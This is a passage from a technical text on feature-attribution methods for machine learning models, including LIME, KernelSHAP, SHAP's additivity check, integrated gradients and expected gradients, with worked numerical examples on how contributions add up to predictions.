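and each switch has a weighted average of 2/3. The contributions are 3.33 × 1/3 = 1.11 and 2.33 × 1/3 = 0.78. Starting from 3.89, they lead to 5.78, which misses the prediction of 6 by 0.22.

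The base value is now a local average of predictions, as in Neighbourhood SHAP. The contributions explain why the prediction is higher than the average for similar inputs, not why it is 5 above the population average.

Some software instead centres a local surrogate on the population. The version of LIME described in PiML's *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)* fits a lasso and, by default, subtracts each feature's population mean before multiplying by the coefficient. In its example, a model predicts bicycle rentals at 11 in the morning. The hour has the largest effect without centring but a negligible one with it, because 11 is close to the average hour. According to PiML, centring moves the effect into the intercept.

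That new intercept is g(μ), the surrogate's prediction for an average input. The effects and the intercept still add up to g(x). But g(μ) is extrapolated from samples near 11 o'clock on a particular day, so it may not be close to the model's average prediction. Centring on the population turns the surrogate's contributions into those in the two-error formula, so the formula's average error applies to them.

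### What LIME returns for a linear model

For a linear model the right contributions are known, so an explanation method should at least recover them. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first theoretical analysis of LIME on this case. They simplified the method by drawing the artificial inputs from a normal distribution with the same spread for every feature, using that distribution's exact quantiles for the bins, dropping the penalty, and basing the weights on the actual distance from x instead of the number of differing bins.

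Their theorem concerns a model with coefficients a₁, …, aₚ. With enough samples, LIME's coefficient for feature j is close to a fixed value with high probability, and that value is aⱼ times a factor that does not depend on the model. Rewritten in terms of averages, it is

aⱼ × (average of feature j inside its bin − average of feature j outside its bin),

where both averages use LIME's weights. The result is partly reassuring. A feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient near zero, and repeated runs agree if the sample is large.

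But the factor differs from feature to feature and depends on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features and a width of 1, and the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. The width should not affect the coefficients, though they can legitimately differ in size because contributions also depend on how far each value is from its average. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero but that of x₁ was not. A coefficient is zero when the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the feature's bin, because the feature's average is then the same inside and outside the bin.

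A corollary gives the surrogate's error at x. In the same terms, the surrogate's prediction approaches f(m), where m is the weighted average of the samples in the same bins as x. The error is therefore

a₁(m₁ − x₁) + … + aₚ(mₚ − xₚ),

which is zero only if x sits at the average of its bins or if the terms happen to cancel. More samples don't remove the error, because it comes from the bins. So even for a linear model, where a linear surrogate could have been perfect, LIME's intercept and coefficients generally don't add up to the prediction.

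*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* extends the analysis to the default sampling and weights, arbitrary bins and nonlinear models. The theory still leaves out the penalty, but Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments include it, and their results closely match the theory at ordinary kernel widths. For a linear model, the coefficient is again the slope times the difference between the averages inside and outside the bin. The kernel width no longer affects the coefficient, because by default every bin except the explained input's own has the same weight.

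We can apply this to the linear example from earlier sections, f(x₁, x₂) = 20 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ at (12, 3), with x₁ spread evenly from 0 to 20 and x₂ from 0 to 8. The value x₁ = 12 is in the bin from 10 to 15, which averages 12.5. The other three bins average 2.5, 7.5 and 17.5, so their overall average is 9.17. LIME's coefficient for x₁ is 2 × (12.5 − 9.17) = 6.67. The value x₂ = 3 is in a bin that averages 3, and the other three bins have an overall average of 4.33, so the coefficient for x₂ is −3 × (3 − 4.33) = 4.

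| | Exact contributions | LIME with many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 28 | 25.33 |
| x₁ | 4 | 6.67 |
| x₂ | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 10.67 |
| End | 35 | 36 |

LIME's total is more than 50% too large, and its intercept is neither the model's intercept of 20 nor the average prediction of 28. Most of the error in the total arises because the contributions aren't centred. Each switch equals 1 in a quarter of the unweighted samples, so multiplying the coefficients by 1 − 1/4 centres them. This gives contributions of 5 and 3, which raise the average prediction of 28 to 36. The remaining error of 1 comes from the bin for x₁, whose average is 12.5 instead of 12.

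Every input in the same bins gets the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The model predicts 31.5 for (11, 3.5) and 40.5 for (14, 2.5), but LIME's surrogate predicts 36 for both. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that LIME cannot satisfy local accuracy, because one set of numbers cannot add up to two different predictions. Narrower bins reduce the problem, and users can turn the binning off.

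Changing the number of bins can reduce a coefficient to zero. With five bins instead of four, an x₁ of 11 falls in the bin from 8 to 12. The average in that bin is 10, the same as the average across the other four, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrate this effect with a ten-feature linear model. For an input near the centre of the data, all the coefficients are clearly different from zero with four bins and close to zero with five.

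They object that a change of bins should not erase a meaningful feature. But compared with centred contributions, the four-bin result can be more misleading than the five-bin result, because a feature close to its average should have a small contribution. At x₁ = 10.1, the exact contribution is 0.2, five bins give a coefficient of 0, and four bins give 6.67. At x₁ = 11.9, near the edge of the middle bin, the exact contribution is 3.8, and neither choice of bins gives a coefficient close to it.

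The kernel width matters again for nonlinear models. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regression model on wine data and explained one prediction at many widths. One feature's coefficient changed sign as the width varied. They recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory. At widths near zero, all the coefficients shrank to zero. The ridge penalty is a likelier cause than the formula itself, which is the explanation they give, because at a tiny width nearly every sample has almost no weight and the penalty dominates the fit. Their explanation cannot be right in general, since their formula for linear models does not depend on the width.

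At large widths with four bins, a feature's coefficient is 4/3 times the difference between the average prediction over samples in the same bin as x for that feature and the average over all samples. Both averages cover the whole range of the other features, so the coefficient can reflect what the model does far from x. Garreau and von Luxburg show this with a decision tree trained on two features, whose output is flat except for one bump. They explain inputs that are far from the bump but have nearly the same value of x₁. Changing x₁ slightly at those inputs does not change the prediction, but LIME gives x₁ a large positive coefficient because some of the samples in the same x₁ bin fall on the bump.

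## How KernelSHAP forces the total to match

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's constrained version of LIME's regression, explains a prediction in four steps:

1. It selects coalitions of features, or uses all of them if there are few.
2. For each coalition S, it calculates v(S), the average prediction when the features outside S take their values from the background data.
3. It gives each coalition the weight

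   π(S) = (p − 1) / [C(p, |S|) × |S| × (p − |S|)],

   where p is the number of features and C(p, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. This formula is the Shapley kernel.
4. It fits the additive explanation g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₚzₚ, in which each zᵢ is the on/off switch for feature i, to the averages by weighted least squares.

With four features, a coalition of one or three features has a weight of 1/4, and a coalition of two has a weight of 1/8. The kernel therefore gives more weight to small and large coalitions than to medium-sized ones, whereas LIME's weights keep falling as more features are switched off.

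For the empty and the full coalition, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. Any error there would make the weighted sum of squares infinite, so the surrogate has to match both averages exactly:

φ₀ = v(∅) = E[f(X)],

φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₚ = v(all features) = f(x).

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives local additivity. A computer cannot work with infinite weights, so Lundberg and Lee suggest using the two equations to eliminate two unknowns before the fit.

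This is easy to do by hand for the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (3, 2). The averages are 1 for the empty coalition, 3 for x₁ only, 2 for x₂ only and 6 for both. The constraints give φ₀ = 1 and φ₂ = 5 − φ₁, which leaves one unknown and two coalitions, each with a weight of 1/2. The surrogate's errors are

x₁ only: 1 + φ₁ − 3 = φ₁ − 2,

x₂ only: 1 + (5 − φ₁) − 2 = 4 − φ₁.

The sum ½(φ₁ − 2)² + ½(4 − φ₁)² is smallest at φ₁ = 3, so φ₂ = 2. These are the Shapley values, and they add up to 5. The surrogate is now exact for the empty and full coalitions but 1 too high for each of the other two.

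### Why these weights give Shapley values

Take two features, i and j, and move a little credit from j to i. The total stays the same, and the surrogate changes only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. These coalitions come in pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T is any set of the other features. Both members of a pair have the same size and so the same weight. At the least-squares minimum, moving credit cannot reduce the error, and setting the derivative to zero gives

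φᵢ − φⱼ = the weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all T,

with weights π(T ∪ {i}).

The Shapley formula leads to the same average. If we subtract φⱼ from φᵢ, the difference v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) appears twice, once for joining T itself and once for joining after the other feature. The two weights add up to

|T|! (p − |T| − 2)! / (p − 1)!.

The Shapley kernel is this number times (p − 1)/p, which is the same for every T and so does not affect the average. The regression therefore gives the correct difference between any two contributions. Together with the correct total, which the constraint enforces, these differences determine each contribution. In the running example, T can only be empty, so φ₁ − φ₂ = 3 − 2 = 1. Since the contributions must also add up to 5, φ₁ = 3 and φ₂ = 2.

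### Presence and absence instead of slopes

SHAP's documentation describes KernelSHAP's results both as Shapley values and as coefficients from a local linear regression. The second description is correct but easy to misread, because the regression's inputs are the presence or absence of each feature, not the feature's value. The contribution of 3 for x₁ therefore compares x₁ = 3 with letting x₁ vary over the background data, and is not the effect of raising x₁ by one unit.

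At (3, 2), the model's slopes are 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, so the feature with the larger contribution has the smaller slope. A feature's contribution and slope can also have opposite signs. For f(x) = x², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the contribution of x is 3 at both x = 2 and x = −2, but the slope is 4 at x = 2 and −4 at x = −2. With only one feature, the two constraints determine the contribution without any fitting.

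KernelSHAP's surrogate also cannot estimate the prediction at a nearby input such as (3.1, 2), because it takes only combinations of switches as input, and no combination represents a slightly different value of x₁.

### The total with only a few coalitions

With many features, the software has to sample the coalitions. By default, SHAP's kernel explainer allows 2p + 2,048 evaluations per prediction for a model with p features, and each evaluation covers one coalition. With up to 11 features, that is enough to cover every coalition. With 20 features, it covers 2,088 of about a million, or 0.2%.

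The total is exact even so. As Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, point out, the constraints need only the averages for the empty and the full coalition. The software calculates these two directly, whatever other coalitions it samples. Covert and Lee also write out the solution. Let Δ be the required total, f(x) − E[f(X)], and let **1** be a list of ones. Then the contributions are

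A⁻¹b − A⁻¹**1** × (**1**ᵀA⁻¹b − Δ) / (**1**ᵀA⁻¹**1**).

The matrix A records how often each pair of features appears together in the sampled coalitions. The list b has one entry per feature, which reflects the model's output in the coalitions that contain it. To add up the contributions, we multiply by **1**ᵀ, which gives

**1**ᵀA⁻¹b − (**1**ᵀA⁻¹b − Δ) = Δ.

Everything that depends on b cancels. If a bug replaced b with random numbers, the contributions would be meaningless but would still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

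Suppose that software draws four coalitions at random in the running example, where the only choices are "x₁ only" and "x₂ only". (Real software would simply use both.) The fit then depends on how many draws are of each kind:

| Draws of "x₁ only" | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 3 of 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 of 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 1 of 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
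| 0 of 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5 |

Only the middle row is right, and the first row ranks the features in the wrong order. A user who sees just one row and its total can't tell whether that row is right.

Another default setting can distort the contributions just as invisibly. Since version 0.47.0, SHAP's kernel explainer has kept only ten features in the regression unless the user changes this. Suppose a linear model has 20 features that each contribute 1. The contributions of the ten features that are kept must still add up to 20, so each gets about 2, and the other ten get 0.

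### How large the sampling error is

Researchers had questioned whether KernelSHAP is unbiased, meaning that its contributions are right on average over many runs. This is hard to prove because A and b both vary with the sample and the formula inverts A. Covert and Lee therefore built a version that is easier to analyse. It calculates A exactly from the known probability of drawing each coalition, and estimates only b from the sample. They proved that this version is unbiased.

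They then used each version 250 times to explain the same prediction from a model trained on census income data, and split the error into bias and variance. Variance accounted for most of the error in both versions. The original KernelSHAP had almost no bias and a much lower variance than the unbiased version.

In a larger comparison, Covert and Lee explained 100 predictions from each of four datasets and counted the samples that each version needed for the same accuracy. They also tested paired sampling, which follows every sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the features that the first one leaves out. The table gives the number of samples relative to the fastest version on each dataset:

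| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |
| Unbiased, paired | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| Original | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| Original, paired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the German credit data, the unbiased version needed more than 1,200 times as many samples as the original. But all four versions impose the same constraint, so their totals are equally exact.

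The unbiased version, which uses the exact A, gives worse results because it loses a cancellation of errors. In the original version, A and b come from the same sample, so an accidental surplus of one kind of coalition affects both, and much of the error cancels. If three of the four draws in the running example are "x₁ only", the original gives 2.5 and 2.5, but the unbiased version gives 4.25 and 0.75. Its error is 2.5 times as large, so it would need about six times as many draws for the same accuracy. The difference is even greater for an additive model, where the correct contributions fit every coalition perfectly. The original version finds them as soon as the sample is varied enough to determine the fit, while the unbiased version continues to fluctuate.

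Pairing made the original version nine times faster on average. In the running example, "x₁ only" and "x₂ only" are complements, so a single pair gives the exact answer. This exactness extends to any model whose interactions involve at most two features at a time. In such a model, the correct contributions give the surrogate the same error for a coalition and its complement, like the two errors of 1 in the example. Because the contributions must keep the same total, changing them raises the surrogate's output for one coalition by as much as it lowers the output for the other. When the two errors are equal, this cannot reduce the sum of their squares, so the correct contributions remain the best fit. Interactions among three or more features can make the two errors differ.

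Covert and Lee could guarantee a benefit from pairing only for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, and only under a condition on the model. *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* (2025) proves a benefit for KernelSHAP itself. *Adalina* (2026) gives an exact condition under which pairing reduces the error in a related family of estimators, so pairing does not improve every method.

Because KernelSHAP forces the total to match, users need another way to judge the sampling error. Covert and Lee found that the variance of KernelSHAP's estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples. They suggest running several small, independent estimates alongside the main one, measuring how much these vary, and scaling the result to the full sample. They recommend stopping when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest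 contributions. If the standard deviation is 5% of that gap after 1,000 samples, the user can expect to need about 25,000 samples to reach 1%. In their tests, such forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as sampling went on.

The R package *kernelshap* builds on this work. By default, it calculates exact contributions for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with paired sampling for more. The code in *utils kernelshap* constrains the contributions to add up to the required total and uses standard errors to determine when to stop. SHAP's kernel explainer does not report standard errors, but users can repeat the explanation with different random seeds and compare the results.

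### Choosing better coalitions

Much of the recent work on KernelSHAP concerns which coalitions to sample. The original method draws them in proportion to the Shapley kernel. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP, from 2025, draws them in proportion to their leverage, a statistical measure of how much a data point can influence a regression. They showed that the leverage of a coalition is 1/C(p, |S|), so every coalition size is equally likely. For the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, *Adalina* derives an optimal distribution between these two. With 20 features, the three compare as follows:

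| Sampling rule | Chance of size 1 or 19 | Chance of size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley kernel | 29.7% | 2.8% |
| *Adalina* | 18.5% | 4.0% |
| Leverage | 10.5% | 5.3% |

The original rule uses almost a third of its draws on coalitions of size 1 or 19. There are only 40 of these, so many of the draws are repeats. Leverage SHAP spreads its draws more widely and then reweights them, so the fit still approximates the one with the Shapley kernel. According to the formulas in *RelShap*, Leverage SHAP also gives each feature an equal share of the total before the regression, which then estimates only the departures from that equal split.

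*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) compares how many samples are enough for KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP to keep the less predictable part of the error small. The number grows like p log⁴ p for KernelSHAP and p log² p for Leverage SHAP. Both are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they do not prove that KernelSHAP needs more samples on a given model.

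*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) never draws the same coalition twice and provides a way to estimate the remaining variance. *PolySHAP* (2026) instead adds terms to the surrogate for interactions between features. This lets the regression account for effects that would otherwise look like noise, but with 20 features, including every pair raises the number of terms from 20 to 210, and the number of coalitions needed rises with it. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies leverage weights to a method that, instead of fitting a regression, averages the changes when a feature joins a coalition.

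### The additivity check in SHAP

SHAP's explainers for tree models and deep learning models have a `check_additivity` option, which is on by default. For tree models, it tests whether the base value plus the contributions equals the model's output for each explained input. According to SHAP's documentation, this test runs only when the user explains the model's raw output, or margin, which for an XGBoost classifier is the log-odds, so it does not check explanations of probabilities.

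The documentation does not give a numerical tolerance. The release notes for SHAP version 0.47.1, from March 2025, list a fix for a problem with tight tolerances, so small rounding differences had probably been enough to make the check fail. A test of the tree explainer's code, reproduced by the software security company Snyk, requires agreement to within 0.000001, but users may encounter a different tolerance.

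When users add up the contributions themselves, a common mistake is to compare log-odds with a probability, such as the spam filter's 4 with its 0.98. The sums also fail to match if predictions and explanations cover different rows or list the same rows in a different order.

Bugs in the software can cause a mismatch too. Version 0.47.1 fixed a failure of the check caused by an integer too large for its 32-bit format. Version 0.52.0, from May 2026, corrected errors in the starting scores that the GPU version of the tree explainer used for multiclass XGBoost models, which had shifted the totals.

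In the tree explainer, correctly calculated contributions add up to the right total, so a mismatch can expose a real fault. But the contributions can be poor even when the total matches. The explainer has a faster, approximate mode that considers only one order of the features. One order is enough to get the right total, so this mode can pass the check even though, according to SHAP's documentation, it gives too much weight to the lower splits in a tree.

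The kernel explainer's documentation lists no option for checking the total. Such a check could reveal a programming error or a mix-up of scales, but never a shortage of samples, because KernelSHAP forces the total to match. A check would be more informative for Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, whose total is only approximate. A large gap there indicates sampling error, though a small one may just mean that the errors cancelled.

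The check is most useful for neural networks. SHAP's deep learning explainer extends DeepLIFT, which needs a special rule for each nonlinear operation in the network. If the software does not recognise a nonlinear operation, it treats that operation as linear, and the contributions usually no longer add up.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for software that explains models of DNA, demonstrates this with a network that predicts where a protein called GATA2 binds. The tutorial compares one DNA sequence with 20 shuffled versions of it. For a simple output of the network, the contributions missed the right totals by less than 0.0000002, which is rounding error. For a second output, which involved a custom nonlinear layer, they missed by between 0.66 and 1.40, and the software issued a warning. Once the tutorial's author had registered the layer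 as nonlinear, the gaps shrank to rounding error again.

The same tutorial contains a false alarm. For the first output, another library, Captum, gave the same contributions as tangermeme but reported gaps of 2.3 to 3.8. Both libraries had applied a correction for the way DNA is coded as zeros and ones, and the corrected contributions are not supposed to add up. Captum checked the total after the correction, while tangermeme checked it before. Without the correction, Captum's gaps also shrank to rounding error.

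## Contributions computed from gradients

KernelSHAP needs thousands of model evaluations because it treats the model as a black box. Neural networks allow a faster method that uses the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives all these slopes at once.

The simplest way to turn slopes into contributions is gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the value of its feature:

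xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In a linear model, the gradient with respect to a feature is its coefficient, so multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives the uncentred effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this product a reasonable starting point for neural networks because practitioners already use it to debug linear models.

For other models, the total can be far off. In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (3, 2), the slopes are 2 and 3. Both products are 6, and they add up to 12, twice the prediction. The reason is that doubling both features quadruples the output. More generally, suppose that multiplying every input by k multiplies the output by kᵐ:

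f(kx) = kᵐ f(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives

x₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₚ ∂f/∂xₚ = m f(x).

The products therefore add up to the prediction when m = 1 and to twice the prediction when m = 2. When m = 0, the output does not depend on the overall scale of the inputs, and the products add up to zero.

### The bias term in a ReLU network

Many networks consist of units that apply the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit first adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called its bias. A very small network of this kind is

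f(x₁, x₂) = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2).

At (3, 2) the first unit is on and the second is off, so the network computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2. It keeps computing this linear function until the input moves far enough to switch a unit. At (5, 2) both units are on, and the function is 3x₁ + x₂ − 4. Every ReLU network has this form,

f(x) = w(x)·x + b(x),

where the slopes w and the bias term b are constant within each region and change between regions.

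| Input | Slopes | Gradient times input | Sum | Bias term | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2 and 2 | 6 and 4 | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| (5, 2) | 3 and 1 | 15 and 2 | 17 | −4 | 13 |

The products sum to the prediction only after we add the bias term b(x). In a linear model, the intercept could serve as the base value for every prediction, but here b(x) differs between regions, so the products have no common base value.

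Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe the method as having an implicit baseline of zeros, because x·∇f(x) approximates f(x) − f(0). The approximation can be poor. The small network's output at (0, 0) is 0, but the products at (3, 2) add up to the output there minus −2, the value that the local linear function would have at (0, 0) if it extended that far.

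Developers can remove the bias term by building the network without biases. Doubling every input then doubles the output, so m = 1 and the products add up to the prediction. Arcadia Science did this for networks that predict an organism's traits from its genes, and the slopes reproduced the output almost to machine precision. This restricts the model, which must output zero when every input is zero.

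Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give each bias its own contribution, equal to the bias times the slope of the output with respect to that bias. At (5, 2), the first unit's bias contributes −1 × 2 = −2 and the second's contributes −2 × 1 = −2, which add up to the bias term of −4. Activation functions other than ReLU add a further bias, the intercept of their tangent line. Srinivas and Fleuret found that in practical networks, implicit biases, such as the running averages in normalisation layers, were often much larger than the explicit ones.

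A user may still learn little from an exact account of this kind. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit for the output of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to reject plain gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret's method assigns the whole output to the constant 1 in the formula. The contributions add up to the output, but they don't show the user that it is higher than at x = 0 because x increased.

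For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the input and bias contributions into a map called FullGrad. They first rescale the parts and take absolute values, so the map no longer adds up to the output. It still did better than the competing methods in two tests. Blacking out the pixels it ranked lowest changed the output least, and removing the pixels it ranked highest before retraining reduced accuracy most. A version without absolute values worked better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, a task that depended on the signs of the contributions. These tests measure how well a map ranks pixels, and a good ranking evidently does not require contributions that add up exactly to the output.

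### Why one score per input falls short

Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that two natural requirements for a set of scores, one per input, conflict in general. The first is that the scores depend only on the linear function that applies around the input, so they stay the same throughout the region where that function applies. The second is completeness. If completeness means that the scores themselves add up to the prediction, the conflict is obvious, because their sum is constant within the region while the prediction varies.

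The result covers a weaker requirement, that there only be some fixed rule for recovering f(x) from the scores and x together. Slopes almost meet it, because multiplying each slope by its feature and adding the products gives f(x) without the bias term.

The proof shows that no other choice of scores can make up for this. With p features, a linear function has p slopes and one bias term, or p + 1 numbers. A list of p scores has too little room for them, so two different linear functions must share the same scores. The recovery rule would then return the same predictions for both functions throughout the region, which is impossible because they are different. (Counting numbers is not quite enough, since one decimal can encode two by interleaving their digits. The argument needs the scores to change continuously with the slopes and the bias term.)

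Completeness relative to a baseline has the same problem when the input and the baseline lie in different regions, because their bias terms usually don't cancel. The conflict doesn't arise in a network without biases, in a linear model, or when the input and the baseline share a region. In all other cases, a method with one score per input can't have both properties.

### Adding up slopes along a path

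Integrated gradients gives up the first property to get the total right. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline input r and move from it to the explained input x in a straight line. A feature's contribution is the distance it travels times its average slope along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα.

To derive the total, let h(α) be the model's output after a fraction α of the journey, so that h(0) = f(r) and h(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

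h′(α) = (x₁ − r₁) ∂f/∂x₁ + … + (xₚ − rₚ) ∂f/∂xₚ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0) = f(x) − f(r) on the left and the sum of the contributions on the right.

The derivation holds for functions with kinks, such as ReLU, but not for functions whose output jumps. A decision tree's output jumps between regions and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so every feature's contribution would be zero even if the predictions at r and x differed.

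In the running example, take the path from (1, 1) to (3, 2). After a fraction α of the path, x₁ is 1 + 2α and x₂ is 1 + α. The slope for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which rises from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5. The slope for x₂ is the current value of x₁, which averages 2. The contributions are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 1 × 2 = 2, which add up to 6 − 1 = 5.

These are also the Shapley values for that baseline. In other cases the two methods can split the same total differently, because Shapley values come from changing the features one at a time, while integrated gradients moves them all together. For x₁²x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one along the straight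 path, but the Shapley values are again 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

Srinivas and Fleuret object that integrated gradients can rank features differently within one linear region. Their function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the contributions are:

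| Input | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three inputs, yet x₂ ranks first at (1.5, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret consider this counter-intuitive, but the ranking is right for contributions that account for the whole rise from the baseline, because two-thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where x₂ matters more. The slopes give the current sensitivity.

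Software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at a number of points. With equally spaced points that end at x, the running example gives:

| Points | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 5.50 |
| 20 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 5.10 |
| 100 | 3.01 | 2.01 | 5.02 |

With one point, the software uses only the slopes at x, which gives the contributions of the tangent plane. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off. This check is more useful here than for KernelSHAP, which forces the total to match.

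### From the mean input to the average prediction

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, such as a black image, so that the contributions approximately add up to the prediction itself.

An analyst who wants the prediction minus the average prediction might use the mean input as the baseline instead, so that the contributions add up to f(x) − f(E[X]). In the running example, where the mean input is (1, 1), this gives the right total of 5 as long as the features are independent. If their covariance is 0.5, the average prediction is 1.5 and the total should be 4.5. But the covariance doesn't change the path from (1, 1) to (3, 2), so integrated gradients still gives 3 and 2, which add up to 5.

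Choosing a baseline with a prediction of 1.5 would fix the sum of the contributions but not how that sum is divided between the features. The baseline (1.5, 1) gives contributions of 2.25 and 2.25, and the baseline (1, 1.5) gives 3.5 and 1.

Expected gradients solves the problem by averaging integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*). For each baseline r, the contributions add up to f(x) − f(r), so the averaged contributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].

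To see this in numbers, suppose the reference population has eight inputs: three at (0, 0), three at (2, 2), one at (0, 2) and one at (2, 0). Both features average 1 and their covariance is 0.5. For the input (3, 2), integrated gradients gives:

| Baseline | Number of inputs | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
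| Average | | 2.75 | 1.75 | 4.5 |

The total is now right. Compared with the mean-input baseline, each feature has lost half of the covariance.

Averaging over a sample of real images also lets most black pixels receive a contribution. With a black image as the only baseline, a black pixel equals its baseline value, so its contribution is always zero, even if the darkness of that part of the image decided the prediction. Most pixels differ from the corresponding pixel in at least some of the real images.

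Computing a full integral for every baseline would be slow, so Erion and colleagues draw a baseline and a point on its path, calculate the gradient there, and average over many draws. A single draw can be far off. For example, with the baseline (0, 0) and a point nine-tenths of the way along the path, the estimated contributions are 5.4 each. The total is therefore only approximate, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method.

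Erion and colleagues developed the method mainly to penalise a network during training for unwanted patterns in its contributions. One draw per example at each training step was enough, since the errors average out over many steps. In their tests on synthetic data, expected gradients scored higher than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures of how well a method finds the important features, mostly by a few per cent. Their significance test treats the 18 measures as independent, which overstates the evidence because the measures overlap heavily.

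The baselines have to come from the population that the user wants to compare against. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the general rule that contributions add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction over the chosen baselines. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), a common choice is random noise centred on the input being explained. For the model x₁x₂ with independent noise, the average prediction over such baselines equals the prediction, and both contributions are zero.

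### Changing the baseline in a chaotic system

Higgs and colleagues tested the effect of the baseline on the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables, x, y and z. Its state traces a shape with two lobes, and small differences near the centre determine which lobe it enters next. They trained a ReLU network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it accounted for 99.99% of the variation in test data. They then measured each input's importance by adding the absolute values of its contributions to the three forecasts.

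With the mean state as the baseline, integrated gradients assigned similar importance to the two lobes and little near the centre. When the researchers moved the baseline to the far edge of the left lobe, importance fell almost to zero for states near that edge and grew towards the right lobe, where the inputs were furthest from the baseline. The network and the method were the same, and with either baseline the contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Higgs and colleagues warn that an "important" variable may just be one whose value is far from the baseline.

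They also calculated SHAP values using a background of real states close to the one being explained. With this background, x and y were most important near the centre, much as they were with the plain slopes. A local background measures the effect of small, realistic departures from the current state, which matter most where they can move the system into the other lobe.

The mean state is also a poor substitute for the average forecast here. The variables x and y average zero, and z averages about 23.5. When x and y are both zero, the governing equations keep them there while z decays, reaching about 12 after 0.25 time units. But the average forecast of z should be about 23.5, because in the long run later states have the same average as earlier ones. If the network follows the equations at the mean state, its contributions to z are measured from a baseline more than 11 units below the average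 forecast. Higgs and colleagues found that y mattered largely through its effect on the forecast of z, and part of that effect may come from this low baseline. They say that with standardised inputs, gradient times input explains departures from the "mean prediction", but its implicit baseline is the mean state, where the forecast differs from the mean prediction in this system.

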